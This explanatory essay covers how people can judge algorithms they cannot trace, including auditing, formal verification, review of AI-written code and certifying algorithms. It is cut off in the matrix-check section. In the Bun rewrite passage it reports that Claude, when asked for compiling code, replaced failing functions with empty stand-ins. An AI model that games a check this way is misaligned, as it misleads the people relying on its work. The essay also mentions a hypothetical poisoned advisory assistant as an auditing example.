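# Judging algorithms that no one can follow step by step

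## What it means to follow an algorithm, and why people often cannot

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into a result by definite steps. A clerk who doubts a sum can go through the steps again on paper, but many of the computer systems that now decide, calculate or advise are too large, too fast or too strangely built for a person to trace how they reach an answer. This is usually called opacity. A system is opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Philosophers of science, software engineers, auditors and AI researchers have all worked on whether people who cannot trace a system can still tell a good one from a bad one.

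Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to score loan applications, and it turns down a woman who wants to buy a van for her business. The engineer who built the algorithm can open every file, but the score comes from thousands of numbers that no one chose, and the engineer cannot say what any of them stands for. An auditor has the statistical training to study the algorithm, but the bank only lets him submit test applications and see their scores. The applicant has only the letter telling her she was refused. None of them can trace the steps from her application to the refusal.

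### A rule that someone wrote and a rule that no one wrote

The bank might have used something much simpler:

```
score = 600
if years_in_job >= 2:                 score += 40
if years_at_address >= 3:             score += 20
if income >= 5 * payment:             score += 60
if missed_payments >= 1:              score -= 50
if missed_payments >= 3:              score -= 70
if card_balance > 0.8 * card_limit:   score -= 45
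if years_since_bankruptcy < 6:        score -= 150
if score >= 620:                      approve
else:                                 refuse
```

This is a designed system, a program whose rules its builders wrote (or had an AI system write for them). Suppose the applicant has spent four years in her job and one at her address, earns 3,000 a month against a loan payment of 400, has missed one payment, and owes 900 on a card with a limit of 1,000. Her score is 600 + 40 + 60 − 50 − 45 = 605, which is fifteen points too low, so the bank refuses her. Anyone who can read the ten lines can also see that she would have scored 650 and been approved if she had paid the card down to 800.

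A small neural network with two layers of 64 units can use the same eight facts. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the total on if it is above zero. A final unit combines what it receives into a score. The weights and offsets make up 4,801 adjustable numbers. A training program starts them at random values, then repeatedly runs old loans through the network, compares each prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a learned system, meaning that training fitted its behaviour to data and nobody wrote its rules.

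A patient person could still work through this network by hand. One score takes 4,672 multiplications, or about six and a half hours at five seconds each. She would then have the score and every intermediate value, but probably no better idea of why the applicant fell short, because the network has no line about card balances that she could point to. "Following" an algorithm can therefore mean carrying out its steps or understanding how those steps lead to the answer. Someone who works through the ten-line rule does both, but someone who works through the network may do only the first. This network is also tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of weights.

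An algorithm whose rules are all written down can still be too complex for anyone to follow as a whole. The ten lines have 96 possible routes, because the two conditions on missed payments allow three combinations and the other five conditions allow two outcomes each. Adding twenty more independent yes-or-no conditions would bring the number above 100 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that typical scientific software has more than 100 million paths, too many for anyone to test them all.

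### Opaque to whom, and when

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the process, which are roughly the elements that bear on whether to believe its result. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

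Under this definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the person and the moment. The ten-line rule is opaque to an applicant until the bank prints it on the back of the form and she reads it. The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. The stronger notion matters more, because the weaker one is very easy to satisfy. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado has complained that the weaker notion therefore tells us little about any particular technology, since most people do not know even how a printer binds a book.

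Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, programs that work out the consequences of a scientific model step by step. He claimed that most of them run so fast, and involve so much, that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the computation. The difficulty doesn't come from secrecy or machine learning, and the scientists may have written the equations and code themselves. It also differs from the difficulty of understanding work divided among a large team, where no single member understands everything but somebody has at least checked each part. Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting situation, in which people now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

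*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) separates two obstacles to checking an algorithm's steps. A person may lack access to the steps, for instance because the machine generates and discards them faster than anyone can record them. Or she may have every step but be unable to survey them, meaning that she cannot check them all against the rules in the time she has. The paper's example of a process that avoids both obstacles is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows the processor's circuits. She can justify each step, but if the program were much longer, she would run out of time despite having the same knowledge.

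Julian Newman has objected that opacity of this sort is a symptom of bad engineering. He argues that well-architected software is not opaque, because it consists of modules that people can examine, correct and replace separately. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering produces opacity of its own, since modules work by hiding their inner details from the programmers who use them. Both points seem right and largely compatible. Modules make a fault much easier to find and fix, and they let a team reason about one part while taking the others as given, but they do not enable anyone to review a complete run of the program.

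### Secrecy, skill and scale

The engineer, the auditor and the applicant at the bank face different obstacles, which fit well with the three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell described in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, sets out all three. The auditor faces concealment, because the developer keeps the training data, the code or the model inside the organisation. The applicant faces technical illiteracy, because even if the bank published everything, she could not read it. The engineer faces a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason and attach meanings to things.

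The remedy depends on the obstacle. For lack of skill, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes education and independent experts who advise the people affected. For the mismatch, it proposes models that people can interpret, at a possible loss of accuracy. It offers less hope of ending secrecy, since companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. Yet secrecy is in one respect the easiest obstacle to remove. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret, and a reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the vendor disclosed it. Disclosure would not help the engineer assess the bank's network in the same way, because the engineer already has its 4,801 numbers.

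Skill and scale are harder to separate than Burrell's scheme suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people fully competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for a person to examine. More training would not help them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, and "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, from "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data contain and whether that holds up under new methods or more data. Burrell's scheme is more useful for judging systems because it identifies what a given person would need in order to see more.

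### Four things "good" can mean

People who call a scoring system good may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

They may mean that it is correct, which requires it to meet its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. If the bank's policy penalises bankruptcies in the last six years and a programmer typed seven, the program is incorrect, even if the mistake happens to improve its predictions.

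They may mean that it is reliable in use. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as the extent to which outputs are correct for the intended task, and robustness as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. They add that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not carry over to every other type. A network that performed well with missing entries on the form may still perform badly when interest rates double.

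A system can be correct and reliable and still not suit its purpose. A score that predicts very well whether a borrower will miss a payment in the first year is a poor basis for granting twenty-year mortgages, because the bank asked for a prediction over too short a period.

Lastly, they may mean that it is fair or legitimate to the people it affects. Owotogbe and colleagues define fairness as the extent to which a system avoids unjustified differences in outcomes between people or groups. On the account Rost takes from political theory, legitimacy instead requires that the people bound by a decision have access to reasons that could justify it. A related condition is that they can challenge and override the decision in practice. A bank with a perfectly accurate score would fail both conditions if it gave the applicant no reason and no way to appeal.

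"Fair" has to be defined before anyone can check whether an algorithm is fair. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall how the news organisation ProPublica alleged racial disparity in COMPAS's false alarms, while the developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both had statistics to support their claims, but they judged fairness by different criteria.

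### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by showing that it meets its specification, and validate it by showing that both the system and the specification suit their real-world purpose. In simulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, verification means checking whether the output comes close to the true solutions of the model's equations and whether the code carries out the intended algorithm, while validation means checking whether the model represents its target well enough for the job. At the bank, a programmer verifies the ten lines by comparing them with the lending policy. Validating them requires comparing the policy with how borrowers repay, but the evidence is one-sided because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

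Some philosophers doubt that verification and validation can be separated so neatly. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 1994 that validity is a property of logical arguments, and that modellers encourage overconfidence when they borrow the word. Eric Winsberg's more fundamental objection is that modellers often choose equations as a compromise between what describes the world and what a computer can handle, and sometimes choose them so that one error cancels another. They then adjust model and method together until the results look right, so it is hard to say what it would mean to verify one separately from the other.

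Learned systems complicate the distinction in another way. The builders of the bank's network specified a target, small errors on past loans, which does not determine what the next applicant's score should be. They can still state narrower requirements, such as that a higher income must never lower the score, and try to verify those. Vadlamani and colleagues count the need for a quantifiable specification among the main difficulties of auditing. Regulators have supplied some specifications for fairness, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that much safety research still relies on the view that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

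### What an auditor gets to see

In an audit, someone examines a system against stated criteria and must report a conclusion. What she can conclude depends on what the system's owner lets her see. The table follows Owotogbe and colleagues' division, with the bank's network as the example.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, and nothing more | Invented applications and the scores they receive |
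| White-box | The model's weights and activations (its intermediate values) | The 4,801 numbers, and what each unit computes for a given applicant |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, data, logs, internal test results | The old loans in the training data, the lending policy, the tests before launch |

Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and defines grey-box access as having logs and prompts but no weights. It acknowledges that real access is often fragmented, with weights but no training data, or logs but no prompts. That is a good reason to separate the model's internals from the surrounding records, as the table does.

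To show how access affects an investigation, they imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, bought from another company, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can test whether someone poisoned its training data. The advice firm can compare logs, instructions and stored documents, and may find a corrupted entry there, but it cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only the harmful advice and has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much less confidence. The case is invented, so it would take experiments to show how much more auditors find when they have the model's weights. Vadlamani and colleagues list regulators as typically having grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers and users as having black-box access, but a regulator who arrives after the harm may have no more access than users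 do.

To assess any way of judging a system that no one can follow, we have to ask what it shows, what it leaves to trust and how it can fail. The bank's auditor could submit ten thousand pairs of invented applicants, with the two in each pair differing only in postcode. He would learn how the system scored those pairs that day, but he would be trusting the bank to run the same model on real customers. If the bank then replaced the model without telling him, his finding would no longer apply and he wouldn't know. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note this hazard, since providers can update a model silently and leave an investigator unable to reproduce what she saw.

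## Judging a program by reasoning about its design

Programmers cannot follow every run of a program that runs millions of times a day, so they reason about its text. One short argument can cover every run. The bank's ten-line rule, for example, gives a total of 285 when every penalty applies and 720 when every bonus applies, so anyone who reads it can see, without testing any applications, that no applicant will score outside that range.

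To reason this way about a larger program, programmers divide it into parts and give each part a contract, which states what must be true when the part starts and what the part guarantees when it finishes. The bank's software might include a part that looks up a customer number in a list. Its contract could be that, if the list is in ascending order, the part returns the number's position or reports that the number is absent. A programmer can then write the loan code without knowing how the search works, or write the search without knowing anything about loans. Durán and Formanek's worry that modules hide their inner details matters less if the contracts cover everything the rest of the program relies on.

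### An argument that covers every run

Binary search is a standard way to fulfil that contract. It looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the number it wants (the key), and repeats. Here `a` is a list of `n` numbers in ascending order, with positions counted from 0:

```
low  = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2          (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:        low  = mid + 1
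    else if a[mid] > key:   high = mid - 1
    else:                   return mid
return "not found"
```

Suppose the list is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and the key is 60. On the first pass `mid` is 3, and the program finds 40 there. That is less than 60, so `low` becomes 4. On the second pass `mid` is 5, and the program finds 60. Even a list of a billion numbers takes at most 30 passes.

To show that the program works on every list, we can use this claim: if the key is in the list, it is somewhere from position `low` to position `high`. The claim is true at the start, when `low` and `high` mark the two ends of the list. If it is true at the beginning of a pass and the number at `mid` is smaller than the key, then every number before `mid` is also smaller than the key, because the list is in ascending order. The program can therefore move `low` to `mid + 1` without excluding the key. The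 same reasoning works in the other direction if the number at `mid` is too large, and if it equals the key, the program returns the right position. So each pass either gives the correct answer or leaves the claim true for the next pass.

The loop also has to end. Every pass that doesn't find the key removes at least position `mid` from the range, so the loop either finds the key or empties the range. The claim is still true when the range is empty, and since the key could only be in that range, it is not in the list.

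A statement like this, true before and after every step, is called an invariant. The argument takes two paragraphs and covers every sorted list and every key, including those that nobody will ever test. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM shows how this differs from testing. Readers could refute each program before the sixth by finding one input on which it failed, but they had to find an argument that the sixth was correct, since no number of successful runs would have proved that.

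### The bug that the proof missed

The program above nevertheless has a bug in most common programming languages. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) explained that the bug had sat for about nine years in the version he wrote for Java's standard library, until it broke someone's program. The same bug went undetected for two decades in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a version that Bentley had proved correct and then tested.

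The bug is in the line that computes `mid`. Java stores an ordinary integer in 32 bits, and the largest value that fits is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a search through a very long list has narrowed the range to positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,500,000,000. The sum of those two positions should be 2,700,000,000, which is too large, so it wraps around to −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648. The list has no such position, and the program stops with an error. Bloch says the consequences in C are unpredictable.

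*A Survey of Binary Search* notes that programmers have since debated whether this is a fault in the algorithm or in the integer type. Either way, the reasoning failed because the proof relies on `mid` lying between `low` and `high`, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not always of 32-bit integers. A contract that limited the list to a billion entries would have made the proof sound. So would computing `mid` as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number that is too large. In the example, this formula adds 150,000,000 to 1,200,000,000.

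Bloch's fix for C and C++ was also flawed. In 2008 Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that it still added two signed integers, and that the C standard leaves the result undefined if such a sum overflows. Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. That is sensible advice, but testing would probably not have exposed Bentley's bug, because it appears only in lists of roughly a billion entries, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s.

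### Letting a machine check the proof

Someone who proves a program correct on paper can easily overlook an assumption like Bentley's. That mistake is harder to make with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If the definitions describe 32-bit addition accurately, nobody can complete a proof of binary search without dealing with overflow at the line that computes `mid`.

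The seL4 microkernel is a large example. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part very small. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented in *seL4* what was, to their knowledge, the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a notation close to the processor's own instructions.

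The team described the kernel at three levels. The first, the specification, defines the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel produces it. The second is more detailed and includes the data structures and algorithms. The team produced it by writing a working prototype in the programming language Haskell and automatically translating it into the language of their proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The third is the C code, which they wrote by hand. They then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the detailed description, and that every step there matches one the specification allows, so the C code can never do anything the specification rules out.

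The team spent most of its effort on invariants. It proved more than 150 of them, which meant showing that every kernel operation preserved each one. Some, like the binary search claim, are easy to state. For example, in a list whose items point both forwards and backwards, each backward pointer leads to the right item. Others connect distant parts of the kernel. For example, if a permission to reply to a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage of the proof, from specification to detailed description.

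The result is much stronger than anything testing could provide. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program running on it can subvert it with malformed requests, even one written by an attacker. Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and an adaptation of the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the detailed description or changes made in one place and forgotten in another. Many of these were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

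Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, puts the verified part of the kernel at 7,500 lines of C. Klein and colleagues state that their 2009 proof assumes that the hardware works, that the compiler translates C correctly into machine instructions, and that the assembly code and the code that starts up the kernel are right. Later work removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the kernel's machine instructions correctly implement the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems has also extended the proof to system start-up and to several types of processor.

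The proof also assumes that the specification is right, which is a different sort of assumption. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic could say they have shown only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is easier to reason about, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that whole classes of bugs can no longer occur. This seems a good reply for a kernel, whose users mostly agree on what it should do, but it would be weaker for the bank, where much of the disagreement is about the lending policy.

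Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries that others could reuse. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about 6 person-years. Adding one new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. But a simple addition took a day to write and less than a week to verify.

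### The dispute over whether proofs can justify trust in programs

Thirty years before the seL4 proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that efforts of this kind would fail. They started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A proof on paper isn't enough, they argued, because published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, about how many colours a map needs, stood for eleven years before someone found a fatal flaw in it. American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged their proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake.

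De Millo and colleagues argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process. Mathematicians explain a proof to their peers, who put it in their own words, generalise it, use it in other work and connect it to other fields. A theorem that survives this process is probably true. In their view, proofs about programs do not go through it, because they are long, tedious and almost impossible to read, and nobody would want to discuss them informally. People can therefore only believe these proofs blindly or not at all. De Millo and colleagues added that real programs keep changing and have very complex specifications, and that success with small textbook algorithms does not carry over to them.

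The paper still divides computer scientists. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* that Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of 46 classic papers, and that one of Lewis's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

The argument about reading is less convincing now. The seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, but nobody has to read them, because Isabelle checks each step. Isabelle can also export the proof for a small, independent checker, so people don't have to trust all of Isabelle. They do have to read the specification and the list of assumptions, which are short enough to discuss and criticise in the way that De Millo and colleagues admired. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, similarly accept that proof and programming are social activities, but deny that formal verification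 conflicts with this.

The points about change and specification have held up better, as the seL4 team's own effort shows. These points also help explain why such proofs are still rare outside small, critical programs. AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce the effort, and a proof checker applies the same standard whoever wrote the proof. But people would still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

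The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about abstract things, such as an algorithm or a program for an idealised machine. But a program running on a physical computer is a causal process, and only observation can tell us whether that computer behaves like the idealised one. Defenders of verification tend to start from the opposite view, that "programs are just mathematics in the end", as Klein puts it in *Correct OS kernel?*.

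Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do, and Klein and colleagues agree that verification always rests on assumptions. However, better models can narrow the gap between the proof and the machine. Bentley's proof failed because the computer's arithmetic differed from his idealised version, and a more accurate model of that arithmetic would have exposed the bug. An overheating chip may still make a proven program fail, so users have to test the machine as well. If they find a fault, they can at least limit their search to the listed assumptions.

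### What builders know that the text leaves out

Proofs and contracts concern the text of a program. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this text is a by-product, and that programmers mainly build a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part of the program is as it is and how the program should change when the world does. Naur thought that no documentation could fully convey the theory.

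His main example was a compiler that one team wrote and another had to extend. The second team had the complete code, full documentation and the first team's advice, but it repeatedly proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already made possible and would have spoiled that structure. Each time, the first team saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted. After other programmers had worked on the compiler for some years without such guidance, its original design was still visible but no longer useful.

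If Naur is right, an auditor who can't consult a program's builders may be able to tell that it works today, but will be poorly placed to judge a proposed change. The seL4 project suggests that written invariants can help, because each one records a piece of the builders' theory. When the team added the feature that broke assumptions across the kernel, the failing proof showed where the conflicts were, but the team still needed people who understood the design to decide what to do about them.

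### Code that few people read

Naur assumed that somebody had the theory to begin with. If an AI system writes the code and hardly anyone reads it, perhaps nobody has the theory. Two accounts from July 2026 show what can replace human reading.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues traditionally review before anyone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

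The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while about half continued to receive a human approval with no comment. So for most changes, people relied on an automated reviewer to check correctness, and sometimes a person also approved the change without comment.

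Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. They also note that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

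These measures are also a poor test of Naur's concern. His compiler deteriorated over years as people who did not understand its design kept adding to it, and a two-week window would not have revealed the damage. One other result might be relevant. Developers who adopted AI produced about 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only about 12 per cent more in older ones, and the increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Perhaps work on older code depends more on knowledge that exists only in people's heads. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

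The other account is by Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used, so he has a stake in the story. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used about 64 instances of the model, Claude, to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took eleven days and added more than a million lines. He estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

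Nobody could have read all of that in the time, and Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million individual checks. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so he could run them on both the old program and the new one. He merged the translation only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. The old program served as a kind of specification, because the translation was supposed to behave the same way.

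Besides the tests, two further instances of Claude looked for faults in every piece of translated code. They saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that it was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code would free a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it. Rust's compiler also rejects most code that could misuse memory in this way, which amounts to a small machine-checked proof about every ordinary line. The compiler does not give that guarantee in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code. Sumner read the translation guide, read much of the code side by side with the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

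Each of these checks could establish only what it tested for. When Sumner asked at one stage for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled. He dealt with this by changing the reviewers' instructions. Even after passing all the tests, the translation turned out to have 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did). All have since been fixed.

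Most of these regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but mean different things. In Zig, the program always runs an instruction placed inside an `assert` check. In Rust, the compiler removes the similar-looking `debug_assert!`, along with any instruction inside it, from the version that users receive. One such instruction added a file to the list that Bun's development server reloads after an edit, so reloading broke for some users but worked in the developers' own builds. As with the binary search bug, the error lay in what the language does with the line, so someone comparing the two lines would probably have approved the translation.

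Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works in practice. Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer and found the unreleased version of Bun, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the translation was in wide use, but not that it was free of faults. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

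The Bun translation is a favourable case for code that few people have read. Its team already understood the old program, and Sumner asked for a line-by-line translation so that this understanding would carry over. The company that He and colleagues studied also used AI to write new features, which had no older version to compare against and whose design perhaps no one had worked out. Passing tests are weaker evidence for such features, particularly if the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests, since a misunderstanding could affect both.

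### Why the method weakens for learned systems

An AI-written program, however strange, is still a designed system, with functions and conditions that someone could give contracts to. The bank's neural network has no such parts. Nobody gave any of its units a job, so there is no contract to check a unit against. The engineer who trained the network may have a very good theory of the training program, but no one ever had a theory, in Naur's sense, of the rule the network ended up with.

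There is also often no specification. One sentence is enough to define the right answer to any binary search, but the bank's network had only the target of keeping its errors on past loans small.

Proof is still possible for narrow requirements, such as that a higher income must never lower the score. Each of the network's 128 units either passes on its total or outputs zero. Once we specify which units do which, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a program can easily check whether a higher income ever lowers it. There are 2^128 conceivable combinations, but far fewer can occur, and verification tools can often rule out many at once, so a proof may be feasible for a network this small. The work grows quickly with size, and a proof would be weak evidence that the scores are good, since a network that gave everyone a score of 500 would also meet the requirement.

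The bank can learn more by reasoning about the ordinary code around the network. Suppose it adds a rule that sends any application scoring below 620 to a loan officer instead of refusing it automatically. A programmer can then prove from a few lines of code that the software will never refuse anyone by itself. The proof does not depend on the network's 4,801 numbers, so it would still hold after retraining.

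## Checking each answer instead of the program

Even when nobody can prove that a program always gives right answers, it may be easy to prove that a particular answer is right. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, we can check by multiplying. The check works whether the program found those factors by a clever method, by luck or with a network that nobody understands. But if the program reports that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the answer alone gives us nothing to check, so the program has to supply evidence as well.

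### An answer that comes with its proof

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that allow each answer to be checked. A certifying algorithm returns an answer along with a certificate, which is extra output that proves that answer right. A checker, usually a much simpler program, reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects them.

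Suppose a host wants to seat five guests at two tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, Cara with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ann. The guests and their quarrels form a graph, a set of points with lines (edges) between some of them. The host's question is whether the graph is bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough to give the two ends of every edge different colours. The program works as follows:

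1. It colours Ann red.
2. It takes each coloured guest in turn and gives the opposite colour to anyone she has quarrelled with who has no colour yet, noting who passed the colour on. So Ann passes blue to Ben and Eve, Ben passes red to Cara, and Eve passes red to Dev.
3. It goes through all the quarrels. If the two guests always have different colours, it answers "yes" and returns the colouring. Here Cara and Dev have quarrelled but are both red. The program therefore answers "no" and traces their colours back until the two trails meet, which gives Cara–Ben–Ann and Dev–Eve–Ann. Together with the quarrel between Cara and Dev, the trails form a ring of five quarrels.

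A ring found this way always has an odd length. Colours alternate along each trail, so if two guests have the same colour, the lengths of their trails add up to an even number, and the quarrel between the two guests adds one.

To check the "no", the host confirms that all five quarrels are on her list and that they form a ring. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the two tables, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. If Cara and Dev made up, the program would answer "yes" and put Ann, Cara and Dev at one table and Ben and Eve at the other. The host would then check that each of the four remaining quarrels is between guests at different tables.

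The fact that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd ring matters to the programmer, who wants the program to find a certificate every time, but the host doesn't need to know it. A wrong answer has no valid certificate, so a correct checker will reject any wrong answer that a bug produces. McConnell and colleagues stress that, besides having a simple checker, the user must be able to see why the certificate proves the answer.

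Certificates can also show that no better answer exists. Suppose a program assigns workers to jobs, one each, and reports that at most three jobs can be filled. Its certificate could be a list of three names, each a worker or a job, such that every permitted pairing includes at least one of them. No assignment can use a name twice, so none can contain more than three pairings. Anyone can check the list, even though finding the best assignment takes a fairly intricate algorithm.

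### A planarity test that was wrong for two years

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a mistake in LEDA, their widely used library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a test of whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat page with no edges crossing. The test used an algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan that was known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no edges crossing. They took some days to find the bug. Mehlhorn, Neumann and Schmidt write in *Certifying 3-Edge-Connectivity* that it was discovered only after two years of intensive use.

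The program already returned an embedding, in effect a drawing of the graph, whenever it answered "planar". The wrong answers were "no" answers, which came without evidence, and users accepted them partly because they trusted the algorithm. McConnell and colleagues fault algorithm designers as well, for regarding their work as finished once they had proved the algorithm correct on paper.

The repaired program also gives evidence for "no", by pointing out a pattern in the graph that can't be drawn flat. Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of two such patterns, possibly with extra points along its edges. One has five points, each joined to all the others, which makes ten edges. Euler's formula shows why it can't be drawn flat. In any connected flat drawing, the points plus the regions equal the edges plus two, counting the outside as a region, so this pattern would need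 seven regions. But each region has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two regions, so ten edges can form at most six regions. A user who understands this argument, and a similar one for the other pattern, can accept the "no" without knowing how the program found the pattern.

At first, the version that produced a certificate was slower. It took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the old version took time proportional to the size itself, and Mehlhorn and Näher needed some years to develop a certifying version that was as fast as the old one. For other problems, programmers had fast algorithms for decades before anyone found a convenient certificate. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms and prove that any deterministic program can, in a weak sense, be turned into one. However, their construction uses a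 formal proof that the program is correct, which people usually lack.

In the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, which have the same title as the survey, Mehlhorn concludes that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker, because users need to understand the checker and the meaning of the certificate but not the program. A good certificate therefore lets users check answers from a program that is secret or too large to follow, and greatly reduces the skill they need.

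Checking each answer still requires trusting the checker. Mehlhorn's group formally verified a checker for the kind of job assignments described above, and listed five conditions that it must test. LEDA's checker tested only three of them. For instance, it did not check that the input allowed every pairing in the proposed assignment. But a checker this small is at least a realistic candidate for the kind of machine-checked proof that took years for seL4.

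### Checking with random questions

Some answers are easy to check even without a certificate, if we accept a tiny chance of error. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found an example in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and gives C as the product. Checking C by redoing the calculation with the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for n-by-n matrices, or a billion when n = 1,000.

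Freivalds's check instead uses a random vector r, a column of n zeros and ones, each chosen by a coin toss. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final column with C times r. If C is right, the two columns always agree. Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, because it multiplies a table by a column three times.

Here is a small case in which the program has made one mistake:

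```
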